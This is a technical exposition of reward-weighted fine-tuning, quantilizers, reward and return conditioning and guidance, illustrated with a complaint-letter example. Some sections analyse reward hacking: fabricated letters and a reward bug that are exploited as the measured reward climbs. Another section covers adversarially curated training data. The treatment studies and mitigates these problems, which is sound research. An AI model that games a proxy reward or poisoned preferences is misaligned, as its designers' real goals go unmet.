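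They tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, an image model generated 50,000 pictures, simulated users picked 2,500, and the model trained on those. When the reward was a classifier's probability that a picture showed an aeroplane, the model came to produce almost only aeroplanes. A second reward was the classifier's confidence in its answer, whatever the answer was. This reward favours classes that classifiers predict with higher confidence, even though it looks neutral, and the class proportions grew steadily more unequal.

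Mixing in real data changes the end result. If half of each round's training data comes from the original archive and half from weighted letters at β = 1, the letter-writer settles at 40% angry, 19% polite and 41% documented, with a mean reward of about 1.0. Angry letters can't fall below 35%, because the archive half alone supplies that many. Ferbach and colleagues prove more generally that the mean of exp(r) stays above its starting value, and that the KL divergence from the original data stays bounded if the curated share is small enough (under a quarter when users choose among four). In their CIFAR-10 run with one third curated data, the classes stayed about equally common while the confidence reward rose and then levelled off.

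These results assume that users pick sincerely. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) considers a company that pays people to pick badly on a rival's platform. The outcome depends on the covariance between the exponentials of the genuine reward and the hostile one. The expected reward still climbs to its maximum if the covariance is positive, so careless or merely eccentric users do little lasting harm, but this is no longer guaranteed if the covariance is negative.

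In the CIFAR-10 experiment, genuine users ranked the ten classes, with aeroplanes worth 10 and the last class worth 1. An attacker could reverse 20% of the recorded preferences. After one round, the average reward was 6.36 without an attack and between 5.47 and 5.65 under five different attacks. An even mix of classes would average 5.5, so over one round the attacks did little more than cancel the improvement. Over further rounds, well-chosen reversals led the model to produce mostly the least popular classes. Random reversals had erratic effects, and the model still produced a fair number of aeroplanes and cars.

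Real data gave little protection here. Wei and Zhang found that it pulled the model back towards the ten-class balance of the original photographs, which the users did not prefer either.

### Loss of diversity

In the limit that Ferbach and colleagues describe, the letter-writer produces only documented claims but keeps their variety, because they all get the same reward. The variety depends on the rewards being exactly tied. Fan, Shen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization* that if a single output has the highest reward, repeated weighting ends with the model producing only that output. Scores from a neural network almost never tie. At β = 1, a letter that scores 2.00 doubles its frequency relative to one that scores 1.99 after about 70 rounds, even if the difference in score is noise.

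Variety can also disappear by chance. A phrase that occurs in one letter per thousand has a 37% chance of not appearing in a batch of a thousand letters, and a model that fits that batch exactly can never write it again. Real networks don't fit their data exactly, so the phrase would probably survive a few batches that lack it.

Fewer rounds or a larger β preserve more variety but reduce reward. A penalty for moving away from the original model does the same, but its effect depends on which distribution the distance is measured from. The exponential weight already comes from a KL penalty, as the previous section derived, but that penalty measures distance from whatever distribution supplied the data, which in round two is round one's model. In the letter example, no round has a divergence of more than 0.28 from the one before, and the five divergences add up to 0.78, yet the final model has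 a divergence of 2.79 from the archive. A developer who wants the penalty to limit drift over many rounds has to keep measuring from the archive.

Fan and colleagues worked with flow matching models, which generate an image by moving every point of a noise image along a learned velocity field. The KL divergence takes a lot of computation for these models, so they use the Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how far one model's outputs would have to move to match the other's. This distance is also impractical to compute directly, but they prove that its square is at most a constant times the average squared difference between the two models' velocity fields. They add that average, multiplied by a coefficient α, to the training loss. The networks already output the velocities, so the penalty adds little computation.

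KL divergence depends only on probabilities, so the penalty for replacing polite letters with documented claims is the same however much the texts differ. The Wasserstein distance also depends on how different the outputs are, measured for images by differences in their pixels.

In one test, Fan and colleagues trained a model of handwritten digits to produce only even ones. Without the penalty, the model reached nearly the maximum reward but collapsed. Raising α to 0.8 restored variety with little loss of reward. The trade-off between reward and variety was clearer on CIFAR-10, with a reward for images that compress well. They also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3, a large text-to-image model, to match prompts such as a cat in the sky. Without the penalty, their method and two competing ones all drifted towards nearly identical pictures. Adding the penalty to any of the three prevented this.

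*Fine-tuning Flow Matching Generative Models with Intermediate Feedback* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system by the same group. It also scores partly finished images and limits advantages to between −5 and 5, so that no single example can dominate a round. The system rescales each batch's rewards to run from 0 to 1, so the reward is no longer fixed. The pressure presumably doesn't fade as the outputs become alike, because rescaling stretches even a small remaining difference over the whole range.

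### When the reward is a proxy

Suppose that one letter in 1,000 encloses fabricated evidence, such as a forged receipt or a photograph of somebody else's broken kettle. These letters replace some of the angry ones, whose share falls to 69.9%. The shop believes them and pays a refund plus an apology voucher, for a reward of 3. The developers don't want fraudulent letters and would value each one at −3. The refund is then a proxy reward, a measured number that matches what the developers want for 99.9% of the archive.

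| Rounds at β = 1 | Documented | Fabricated | Mean measured reward | Mean value to the designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.1% | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 21% | 1% | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 48% | 7% | 1.50 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 59% | 24% | 2.05 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 46% | 50% | 2.45 | −0.54 |
| 5 | 25% | 74% | 2.73 | −1.72 |

The measured reward rises in every round, so it doesn't show that the letters start getting worse after round two. This pattern is called over-optimisation, and it occurs here even though the weighting is working correctly. Documented claims outgrow the rest at first because they start out fifty times as common as fabrications, but fabrications gain on them by a factor of e (about 2.7) every round and eventually overtake them.

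Mixing in real data helps only to a limited extent. When half of each round's data comes from the archive, fabrications still reach 28% after five rounds and eventually settle at about 45%, which is nearly all of the non-archive half.

A KL penalty, the usual protection against this kind of failure in language-model training, can't rule it out on its own, because the five-round model is exactly the optimum of the penalised objective at β = 0.2. The penalty subtracts β log 1,000, or 6.9β, from the score of a model that writes only fabricated claims. At β = 0.25, that model scores 3 − 1.73 = 1.27, the same as the best model that never fabricates. At any lower β, fabrications make up most of the optimal model's output.

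In general, a model that always produces a behaviour making up a share s of the data incurs a penalty of β log(1/s). This grows slowly as the behaviour gets rarer, so rarity gives little protection. If only one letter in a million were fabricated, the penalty for always fabricating would be 13.8β, just twice the penalty at one in a thousand. The penalty protects against errors in the reward when they are small compared with β log(1/s), where s is the share of the data they affect.

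If errors can be arbitrarily large, no value of β may be enough. Suppose the shop's software has a bug, so that for every whole number k, about one letter in 10^k contains a string of characters that triggers a payment of k². With k = 100, a model that writes such letters one time in a thousand, and otherwise copies the archive, has a KL divergence of less than 0.23 and gains 10 in mean measured reward. With k = 10,000, writing them one time in a million gains 100 for a divergence of about 0.023. The measured reward can grow without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero. Nearly every letter is still as bad as it was in the archive, because exploiting the bug raises the measured reward more than improving the letters does. Capping the reward prevents this extreme case, but it wouldn't remove the ordinary fabrications.

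### Sampling from the best fraction

Another response limits how much more frequent any single output can become. A quantilizer ranks the outputs of a trusted distribution by reward and samples from the best fraction f, keeping their original proportions. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it for AI systems whose objective leaves out something the operators care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

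In the terms used so far, a quantilizer is filtering with the threshold set at a fixed fraction. Everything it keeps becomes 1/f times as frequent and everything else disappears, so its distribution m satisfies m(x) ≤ p(x)/f for every output. Let h(x) ≥ 0 be the harm an output does, in whatever respect the reward fails to measure. Then

Σ m(x) h(x) ≤ (1/f) Σ p(x) h(x)

The expected harm is at most 1/f times the expected harm under the data distribution. This bound holds even if no one knows what the harm is or which outputs cause it.

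With f = 0.05, the letter-writer samples from all the fabricated claims and 49 in 50 of the documented ones. Its output is 98% documented and 2% fabricated claims, which gives a measured reward of 2.02 and a value to the designers of 1.90. Under exponential weighting, the value to the designers never rises above about 1.1.

The two methods are optimal under different measures of distance. Exponential weighting gives the highest mean reward for a given KL divergence, the average of log(m(x)/p(x)) over the model's outputs. The quantilizer gives the highest mean reward for a given maximum of m(x)/p(x). When exponential weighting is tuned to the quantilizer's KL divergence of 3.0, its measured reward is 2.17, slightly higher than the quantilizer's, but 30% of its letters are fabricated. When it is tuned so that no letter becomes more than 20 times as frequent, its measured reward is only about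 1.0.

The maximum ratio is the right thing to limit if the harm could lie in any output, since in the worst case all of it lies in the output whose probability the model has raised most. This idea underlies Taylor's second theorem, that no other strategy has a better worst-case guarantee. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines when the theorem applies. It applies only if the reward's errors are mainly omitted harms. If the reward instead omits benefits, and the harm from any one action is bounded, either imitating the data or maximising the reward has a better guarantee. If the unmeasured part can be anything, only imitation has a worst-case guarantee.

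Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward, though the aim was to travel and stay upright. In another, a pinball player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Reinforcement learning exploited the flaw in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better than it on the intended measure. Only the quantilizer that kept the best 1% of the hopping demonstrations clearly beat plain imitation, and in the other two tasks quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theorem gave a guarantee only for pinball, but that task had just 380 recorded games, so the best 1% would be about four games. The shortage of data may have mattered more than the theory.

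*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) extends the approach to agents that act over many steps and sometimes observe false rewards. The agent picks a state at random from those whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, then goes to it. If a tenth of those states are corrupt and have a true reward of zero, the agent still gets at least nine tenths of the threshold on average. The general bound is weak, because in many environments an agent can spend only a little of its time in high-reward states.

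*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises several objections. Somebody has to supply the trusted distribution and estimate how much harm it does. A quantilizer also has no particular reason to make the systems it builds, or later versions of itself, quantilizers too. And progressively adjusting f seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

Repeated rounds make selection stricter even when f stays the same. If the developer treats each model's output as the next trusted distribution, two rounds at f = 0.05 sample from the best 0.25% of the archive and three rounds from the best 0.0125%. Fabricated claims rise from 2% after one round to 40% after two and 100% after three. The measured reward rises from 2.02 to 2.40 to 3.00, while the value to the designers falls from 1.90 to 0 to −3.

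## Asking for a high reward instead of weighting by it

A developer can also use reward conditioning, which leaves every weight at 1 and gives the reward to the model as an input. The developer labels each letter in the archive with the refund it earned, and the model learns by ordinary maximum likelihood to write a letter given a complaint and a refund. When a new customer complains about a faulty kettle, the developer gives the model the complaint and asks for a letter that earns a refund of 2.

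Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed it in 2019 as "upside-down" reinforcement learning, because the reward, which other methods predict or maximise, becomes something the network reads. Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, arrived at nearly the same method independently. Their starting point is that a mediocre attempt is a perfect example of how to get a mediocre result, so all data can serve as correct answers to some request. Their loop runs as follows:

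1. Draw a target value, and let the policy act with that target as an input.
2. Label each recorded action with the value it really achieved, whatever the target was.
3. Add the results to a buffer of the latest 100,000 steps, and fit the policy to the buffer without weights.
4. Shift the distribution of targets towards the highest values seen so far, and repeat.

The label can be the return or the advantage. Advantages worked substantially better on every benchmark task tested, possibly because the same requested advantage can suit different situations. In the shop that also sells washing machines, a return of 9 is routine for a washing machine and impossible for a kettle, but an advantage of 1.65 corresponds to a documented claim for either product. On a simulated lunar landing, the advantage version scored 238, against about 150 for Schmidhuber's method.

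The Decision Transformer, introduced by Lili Chen and colleagues in 2021, applies the idea with the type of network behind language models. It treats an episode as a sequence that lists, for each step, the total reward still to come, the situation and the action. When using the trained model, the developer puts the desired total at the start and subtracts each reward as it arrives, so that the request always equals the reward still to be earned.

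For text, the label can be a special token, which developers usually call a control token. Korbak and colleagues put a "good" or "bad" token in front of each passage, depending on whether its score passed a threshold. They trained the model on all the passages and then started each output with the "good" token.

### Which weight a request corresponds to

Let c stand for a label, such as "reward at least 1". By Bayes' rule, a model that has learned the labelled data exactly responds to the request c with

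p(x | c) = p(x) P(c | x) / P(c)

This has the same form as the tilted distribution p(x) w(x) / Z, so asking for c is equivalent to weighting each example by the probability that it carries the label c. For "reward at least 1", that probability is 0 for angry letters and 1 for the rest, so the model writes 83% polite and 17% documented letters, the same mix as after filtering. Asking for "among the best 5%" gives the quantilizer from the previous section.

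Labels assigned partly at random give graded weights. Suppose the developer labels every documented claim "good", each polite request "good" with probability 0.37, and each angry letter "good" with probability 0.14. These probabilities equal exp(r − 2), so asking for "good" gives the same 40/39/21 split as exponential weighting at β = 1.

Kumar and colleagues get the same result by varying the request. If the developer draws the requested reward R with probability proportional to P(R) exp(R/β), where P(R) is its frequency in the data, the outputs follow

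Σ p(x | R) P(R) exp(R/β) / Z = p(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

with the sum running over the possible rewards. At β = 1, the developer asks for a refund of 0 in 40% of cases, 1 in 39% and 2 in 21%, and the model writes the corresponding letters. To move to β = 0.5, the developer changes only the requests, whereas a weighted model would need retraining. (The identity assumes that each letter always earns the same reward. The next section drops that assumption.)

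Someone who wants refunds would not request a refund of zero two times in five. In their evaluations, Kumar and colleagues always request one fixed value, the mean of their target distribution plus one standard deviation. This makes sense as a way to get high scores, but requesting a single value no longer matches exponential weighting.

### What a conditioned model does differently

Even where the two optima coincide, the training differs. At β = 0.25, a thousand weighted letters are equivalent to about 60 unweighted ones, while the conditioned model trains on all thousand at full strength. Kumar and colleagues expected less noisy training for this reason. The gain is smaller than it looks, because the model has to learn whatever is peculiar to documented claims from the 50 letters labelled 2. The other 950 help with spelling, product names and the usual ways of describing a fault.

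When Kumar and colleagues added exponential weights on top of the labels, both versions of their method did substantially better, and the advantage version performed about as well as advantage-weighted regression. On these tasks, concentrating on good actions evidently mattered more than the loss in sample size.

Conditioning also preserves the ability to write bad letters. A weighted model at β = 0.25 writes an angry letter about once in 250 attempts, but a conditioned model writes them fluently when the request is 0. If this system has a high refund as a goal, the goal comes from the request, and the same parameters serve the opposite request equally well. A developer can permanently fix the label at 2, and a customer would then see no difference from a weighted model.

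Asking for a specific reward also steers the model away from anything that earns more. A model asked for a refund of exactly 1 writes only polite requests and no documented claims. This is usually a defect, but it can help when the reward is a proxy. In the archive with fabricated evidence, where the forgeries earn 3, asking for exactly 2 produces only honest documented claims. These are worth 2.00 to the designers, compared with 1.90 for the quantilizer and at most about 1.1 for exponential weighting. The protection depends on knowing what honest letters can earn, and it disappears if some forgeries also earn exactly 2.

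If the developer asks for a reward of 5, which no letter in the archive earned, Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero. The network still produces a letter, but its content depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. Kumar and colleagues hoped their method would generalise to higher returns than the data contain, but conceded that this would sometimes succeed and sometimes fail.

The request can be unrealistic even if each part of it is ordinary. Peysakhovich and Berman (2026), in *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models*, trained a small language model to write molecules in a standard text notation from a list of 25 properties. When the lists came from real molecules, the outputs matched over 95% of the requested properties. They then wrote 24 scoring rules and asked the model directly for the ideal combination of properties under each.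 This usually worked very well. For four rules, though, the ideal combined a high value of one property with a low value of another that normally rises with it, and asking directly did worse than reinforcement learning. For one of these rules, the molecules scored lower than those the model made with no request.

### Strengthening the request

Image generators have a standard way to make a request count for more, called classifier-free guidance, which Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans published in 2022. The idea is to compare what the model would produce with the label and without it, and to exaggerate the difference. Dividing Bayes' rule by p(x) gives

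p(x | c) / p(x) = P(c | x) / P(c)

Raising this ratio to a power w, the guidance weight, and multiplying by p(x) again gives a distribution proportional to

p(x) P(c | x)^w

When the guidance weight w is 0, the label has no effect. At w = 1 the model conditions on the label as usual, and above 1 it favours outputs that fit the label especially well. For the letters with coin-tossed labels, P(good | x)^w is proportional to exp(wr), so a guidance weight of 2 gives the same 13/35/52 split as a second round of training or a β of 0.5.

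A single network can make the predictions both with and without the label if training hides the label on some examples, often about one in ten. At each denoising step of a diffusion model, the sampler subtracts the prediction without the label from the one with it, multiplies the difference by w, and adds the result to the prediction without the label. The same arithmetic applies to a language model's scores for the possible next tokens, although *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that few language-model systems use guidance.

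Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, connected guidance with reinforcement learning. They prove that a guided policy does at least as well as the original if the chance of the label "good" never falls as the advantage rises. The main step is short. Write f(x) for P(good | x)^w and A(x) for the advantage. The average advantage under p is zero by definition, so the average under the guided policy is

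Σ p(x) f(x) A(x) / Σ p(x) f(x) = Cov(f, A) / mean of f

The covariance cannot be negative, because f never falls when A rises. The proof assumes exact advantages and exact sampling.

With CFGRL, the method from Frans and colleagues, a developer can try different guidance weights after a single training run, whereas advantage-weighted regression needs a new run for each temperature. Frans and colleagues compared CFGRL with a diffusion version of advantage-weighted regression on 17 simulated robot tasks, giving both methods the same value estimates. CFGRL scored higher on 14 tasks and lower on two, but there were only four runs per task, and results differed widely between runs.

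Frans and colleagues label an action good if its advantage is zero or more, so P(good | x) is always 0 or 1, and raising it to any positive power w leaves it unchanged. In theory, any w above zero is therefore plain filtering. They acknowledge this and report that raising w helps anyway. One likely reason is that guidance acts on half-finished actions, which can still turn out good or bad. At that stage the probability lies between 0 and 1, so the power has an effect. If so, the finished actions don't follow the formula exactly. *Learn to Guide Your Diffusion Model* (Galashov, Pokle and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar for images, where a large constant weight can make pictures look much better while their distribution moves away from the intended one.

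Frans and colleagues also used the method without a reward, by labelling each action with a place the robot later reached. Guidance with w = 3 did better than the plain request on 17 of 24 tasks, equally well on four and worse on three. In the largest point maze, guidance raised the success rate from 4% to 30%. *CFG-Policy* (2026) extends guidance to policies that keep learning by acting, and combines an exploring policy with an exploiting one during sampling.

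With a yes/no label, the developer has to decide before training what counts as good. Peysakhovich and Berman remove this restriction for models that write token by token. Their molecule model knows properties, and the developer supplies a scoring rule only at use. For each possible next token, the expected final score is a sum over property lists y:

Σ r(y) P(y | text so far) × [P(token | y, text so far) / P(token | text so far)]

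Each ratio is a guidance term for one property list. To simplify the formula, the method takes the logarithm of the ratio and draws the lists from real molecules instead of estimating which lists are still reachable. It also standardises the scores, so that lists with below-average scores count negatively and push the text away from the tokens they make more likely.

This method reached a median of 0.56 over the 24 rules, on a scale where 0 is the model's score without a request and 1 is the score of the ideal properties. Reinforcement learning, which needs a separate run for each rule, got 0.51 after 1,000 steps and 0.59 after 2,000. Asking directly for the ideal properties got 0.78, so guidance is mainly useful when nobody knows the ideal or when it lies outside the data. Guidance also takes a lot of computation, since the 0.56 result used 64 property lists, each requiring its own pass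 through the network for every token.

### Models that ignore the label

All of this assumes that the label affects what the model does. Zhou and Levine (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*, tested this on 20 simulated robot-arm tasks from the OGBench benchmark. They trained a modern version of Kumar and colleagues' advantage-conditioned policy on fixed datasets and then requested different advantages. The actions often had the same advantage whatever the request, and when the request was high, their advantage was frequently lower than requested.

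Two measurements show that the label had little effect. Zhou and Levine computed the direction in which a training step would change the network, once with the true advantages as labels and once with random ones. The two directions had a cosine similarity close to 1, so the network would have learned much the same from random labels. They also changed the requested advantage from the 10th to the 90th percentile while keeping the random starting noise fixed. This moved the actions less than half as much as changing the noise while keeping the request fixed.

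Success rates on the tasks were also nearly the same for all requests. A transformer with more than twice as many parameters didn't help. Its actions varied more with the label, but its training gradients were still insensitive to the label, and its success rate was slightly lower.

In the letter archive, each complaint has exactly one letter, so a network that can predict the letter from the details of the complaint gains very little from also using the refund. The archive has no examples of a different letter to the same complaint leading to a different refund. Sharing parameters across examples lets a conditioned model benefit from bad ones, but it also makes it easy for the model to treat all examples alike.

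Kumar and colleagues had found that their policies roughly achieved the requested values. They credited a design in which the label multiplies the signals in every layer of the network, which worked clearly better than appending the label to the input. Zhou and Levine's version also has such a design, so the design cannot be the whole explanation. Kumar and colleagues tested on easier tasks, using policies that had collected their own data under many different requests. This probably gave the policies more examples of different actions in similar situations.

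Zhou and Levine made two changes to training:

- They split the policy into two networks. One learns plain imitation without labels, and the other receives the label and learns a correction to add to the first one's output. Imitation can no longer account for the correction network's progress, so that network has more reason to use the label.
- For every recorded situation, they drew seven further actions from the imitation network, had a learned value network estimate their advantages, and trained the correction on all eight. In the letter example, this means drafting seven more replies to each complaint and estimating what each would earn.

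Both changes made the policy more responsive to the label and more successful, and together they worked better than either alone. But with the extra actions, the policy trains mostly on actions that were never tried, so it is more exposed to wrong value estimates than advantage-weighted regression, although all the actions come from a model that imitates the data. Zhou and Levine leave the effect of noisy estimates to future work.

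### Contrasting a high request with a low one

Guidance alone doesn't fix the problem that a request for a level discourages better results. Suppose the developer labels each letter with its reward plus bell-shaped noise of standard deviation σ. The guided request for a value y then weights each letter by

exp(−w (y − r(x))² / 2σ²)

which falls off on both sides of y. A larger w only makes the model stick more closely to y.

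Zhou and Levine's solution, contrastive guidance, asks for a high value y₊ and a low value y₋, and adds w times the difference between the two predictions to the prediction without a label. The squared reward appears in both terms and cancels, leaving the weight

exp(w (y₊ − y₋) r(x) / σ²)

This is exponential weighting with β = σ² / (w (y₊ − y₋)), so higher rewards always get more weight. The table gives the shares of angry, polite and documented refund letters under each kind of guidance, with σ = 1.

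| Guidance weight | Asking for 1 | Contrasting 1 with −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 / 35 / 4 | 13 / 35 / 52 |
| 2 | 49 / 48 / 3 | 0.4 / 8 / 91 |
| 4 | 27 / 71 / 2 | 0 / 0.2 / 99.8 |

Neither request has to exceed the highest reward in the data, so the developer can aim for the best results without requiring the network to extrapolate. The contrast also reintroduces the weakness of exponential weighting with a proxy reward. If the archive contains any fabricated letters, a strong contrast makes most of the generated letters fabrications.

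The formula can't describe the trained policies accurately, though. Zhou and Levine standardised the advantages in each situation, contrasted 1 with −1, and used σ = 0.1 on OGBench. At w = 1 this implies a β of 0.005, which would put practically all the probability on the single best action. They also report that σ = 0 works well, but the formula gives no finite weight in that case. The networks presumably blur neighbouring labels together, which would act like a much larger σ. The derivation does establish the direction in which guidance shifts the policy, but the strength has to be found by trial and error. Too large a guidance weight usually made performance worse.

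The full method, Advantage Guidance, was tested on 26 simulated tasks. The 20 from OGBench come with recordings of scripted robots pursuing random goals, and the six from OCBench, a newer benchmark, come with demonstrations by near-expert policies. All methods used the same value estimates. The table gives average success rates in per cent over ten runs. "Actor-critic" refers to EDP, which trains the policy directly to raise the estimated value while staying close to the data.

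| Tasks | Exponential weighting | Filtering | Plain advantage request | CFGRL | Actor-critic | Advantage Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube Single (5) | 87.9 | 75.7 | 91.8 | 84.9 | 99.0 | 94.9 |
| Cube Double (5) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 5.8 | 7.9 |
| Scene (5) | 84.7 | 89.9 | 91.5 | 92.9 | 73.8 | 86.0 |
| Puzzle (5) | 2.3 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 63.8 | 79.3 |
| Block Single (1) | 61.6 | 75.1 | 73.5 | 77.9 | 79.5 | 95.9 |
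| Block Double (2) | 35.4 | 55.4 | 61.8 | 76.5 | 84.0 | 91.4 |
| Chamber (3) | 39.5 | 48.7 | 46.3 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 73.3 |

Advantage Guidance has the highest average in five of the seven groups. The puzzle results are the most striking, because every method based on imitating recorded actions fails almost completely on those tasks. Advantage Guidance falls behind in the Scene group, mostly because of one task where it succeeded 38% of the time and filtering succeeded 85% of the time.

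The plain advantage request beats exponential weighting in all seven groups, even though its label has little effect. Some of the differences are tiny, but they suggest that the weights hurt performance here, perhaps by reducing the effective sample size. Return conditioning does far worse than either, with 27.5% on Cube Single.

Zhou and Levine also compared ways of sampling from one trained policy. On OGBench, a plain request with a well-chosen value did about as well as contrastive guidance, so most of the gain there comes from the training that makes the policy respond to the label. On OCBench, contrastive guidance was clearly better. Near-expert demonstrations cover a narrow range of actions, and requests for high values produced actions outside that range, so success dropped sharply. They tuned the guidance weight separately for each OCBench task but tried only one setting for the plain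 request in the main comparison, which will have favoured their method somewhat.

A simpler method samples several actions from an imitation policy and takes the one with the highest estimated value. With enough samples, it slightly outperformed Advantage Guidance on OGBench, though it used more compute per action. On OCBench, it still performed much worse than Advantage Guidance.

### Where the label enters the network

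Many robot policies now combine a large vision-language model, which reads camera images and written instructions, with a smaller network that produces the movements. The easiest way to add a label is to write "Advantage: positive" in the instructions, but the label then has to pass through the entire language model before it can affect a movement.

In *ALIGN*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared several places to feed the label into the policy, keeping the labels and all other settings the same. They used two real-robot tasks, stacking bowls and hanging a key on a hook, and trained on 100 ordinary demonstrations and 100 with deliberate mistakes followed by recoveries per task. In their best version, the label is combined with the movement network's signal for how far denoising has progressed, and the two together rescale the activity in each layer. They ran each policy 30 times.

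| How the label enters | Bowl stacking | Key hanging |
|---|---|---|
| Written in the instructions | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| Added once to the movement network's input | 76.7% | 40.0% |
| Added in every layer | 83.3% | 40.0% |
| As a separate token | 76.7% | 53.3% |
| Rescaling every layer | 90.0% | 56.7% |

The bottom row has six more successful runs out of 30 than the top row for the bowls and five more for the key, so chance could explain much of the improvement. Wang and colleagues also measured how consistently the predicted movements shift when only the label changes, and the versions with larger shifts generally succeeded more often. They caution that this may not hold elsewhere, since a policy can respond strongly to a label without acting better.

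The written instructions had little effect even when they named the task. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues trained one policy on three tasks and specified in writing which one to do. With these instructions alone, the policy never unscrewed a bottle cap. When they also supplied the task's category through the rescaling route, it succeeded 73.3% of the time.

The labels in these experiments measure progress more than quality. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on pairs of frames from ordinary demonstrations to tell whether the second came at least 30 frames after the first. They then used it to label each moment of the training data positive or negative, depending on whether the robot seemed to have made progress over the previous 50 frames. A clumsy movement that still advances the task therefore gets the same label as a skilful one, so asking the model for a particular label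 cannot select one over the other.

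## Good outcomes that came from luck

In every example so far, letters of the same kind earned the same refund, but most real outcomes depend partly on chance. An outcome is achievable if the model's own choices can bring it about, and lucky if it also took something outside the model's control. Weighting and conditioning both select on results, so a refund of 5 gets the same weight or label whether it was achievable or lucky.

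Suppose the customers of a third shop write two kinds of letter, equally often. A letter to the service desk always earns 1. A letter to the managing director earns 5 if the director opens it, which happens one time in ten, and 0 otherwise. The text of the letter doesn't affect whether the director opens it. Letters to the director therefore earn 0.5 on average, so the best policy is to write to the service desk every time.

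| Training or request | Share of director letters | Mean refund |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 50% | 0.75 |
| Weight equal to the refund | 33% | 0.83 |
| Weight exp(refund), β = 1 | 85% | 0.57 |
| Request for 5 | 100% | 0.50 |
| Request for 1 or more | 9% | 0.95 |
| Request for exactly 1 | 0% | 1.00 |

If the weight equals the refund, then in a set of a thousand letters, the 500 service letters have a total weight of 500. Of the 500 director letters, 50 have weight 5 and the rest have weight 0, for a total of 250. The service desk therefore leads 2 to 1, which is the ratio of the two mean refunds. Štrupl and colleagues prove the general result that weighting by observed returns has the same optimum as weighting by each action's expected return. The luck averages out because the weight is proportional to the return.

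With exponential weights, the 500 service letters have a total weight of 500 × 2.72, or about 1,359. The 50 lucky director letters have a total weight of 50 × 148.4, or about 7,421, and the other 450 add 1 each. The average of an exponential is larger than the exponential of the average, and the gap grows with the spread of outcomes. At β = 1, a director letter counts as much as a letter with a guaranteed refund of 2.76. The trained model earns less than plain imitation would.

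A higher temperature reduces this bias, and above a β of about 3.3 training favors the service desk. The bias can also favor less extreme gambles. In an example from Štrupl and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 1, and the other gives 2 a third of the time and otherwise 0. Replacing each reward r with 3^r changes the averages from 1 and 0.67 to 3 and 3.67, so the second action becomes the preferred one.

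When outcomes depend on luck, repeated rounds are also no longer equivalent to a lower temperature. Two rounds at β = 1 raise the share of director letters to 97%, while one round at β = 0.5 raises it to 99.7%. With weights equal to the refund, repeated rounds help by increasing the service desk's lead to 4 to 1 and then 8 to 1.

The request for 5 fails for a different reason. Bayes' rule multiplies the share of director letters, 50%, by P(5 | director) / P(5) = 0.1/0.05 = 2, which raises it to 100%. It multiplies the share of service letters by 0. The ratio is high for any action that produces 5 more often than the alternatives do, even if that action almost never produces 5.

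### When return conditioning finds the best policy

Asking for exactly 1 works in this shop, but the developer has to know that 1 is the highest reward that can be guaranteed. In other cases, even a sensible request leads to gambling. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, use a game with three actions that are equally common in the training data. One always gives a reward of 1. Another gives 1 half the time, but its losses the rest of the time bring its average to −2.5. A model asked for 1 takes the safe action two-thirds of the time and this gamble one-third of the time, so it averages −0.17. No amount of data changes this, because both actions can lead to a reward of 1.

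Paster and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data, a conditioned model can reliably achieve a requested outcome if and only if the world responds to actions the same way in the episodes that reached that outcome as in the full data. The director opened every letter that earned a refund of 5, but one in ten letters in the whole archive, so a request for a refund of 5 fails this test.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give conditions under which the model earns nearly what the developer requests:

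- The requested return occurs in the data with probability at least α from every starting situation.
- At each step, the reward and the next situation differ from a fixed rule with probability at most ε.
- The request falls by each reward as it arrives, as in the Decision Transformer.

If an episode has H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, then on average

requested return − earned return ≤ ε (1/α + 2) H²

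With ε = 0, asking for the best achievable return gives the best policy if that return occurs in the data. But the developer has to know the best achievable return for every starting situation.

A nearly deterministic world does not guarantee good results, because the bound divides ε by α. Suppose that one letter always earns 0.99, and another, equally common, earns 1 one time in a hundred and 0 otherwise. Then ε is only 0.01, yet a model asked for 1 always writes the second letter and earns 0.01 on average. Only one training example in 200 earns 1, so α is 0.005 and the bound is 2.02, which guarantees nothing when rewards cannot exceed 1.

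Brandfonbrener and colleagues also construct a case where no request produces the best policy. For example, if one letter in a hundred is excellent and succeeds 99% of the time, while the other 99 succeed 1% of the time, half of all successes come from excellent letters and half from lucky bad ones. A model asked for success then writes an excellent letter only half the time and succeeds in 50% of cases, when 99% is achievable. The archive's success rate is 2%, so selecting on results can be a large improvement and still fall well short of the best policy.

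Returns can also mislead in a fully deterministic world, because they depend on the later actions of the policy that collected the data. In another of their examples, the better opening leads to steps worth 1 each if taken correctly, but the policy does so only one time in ten. The worse opening leads to steps worth 0.5, which the policy takes correctly half the time. Most totals are therefore more likely after the worse opening. Only a total above H/2 identifies the better one, and in 20-step episodes such totals occur less than once in ten billion episodes.

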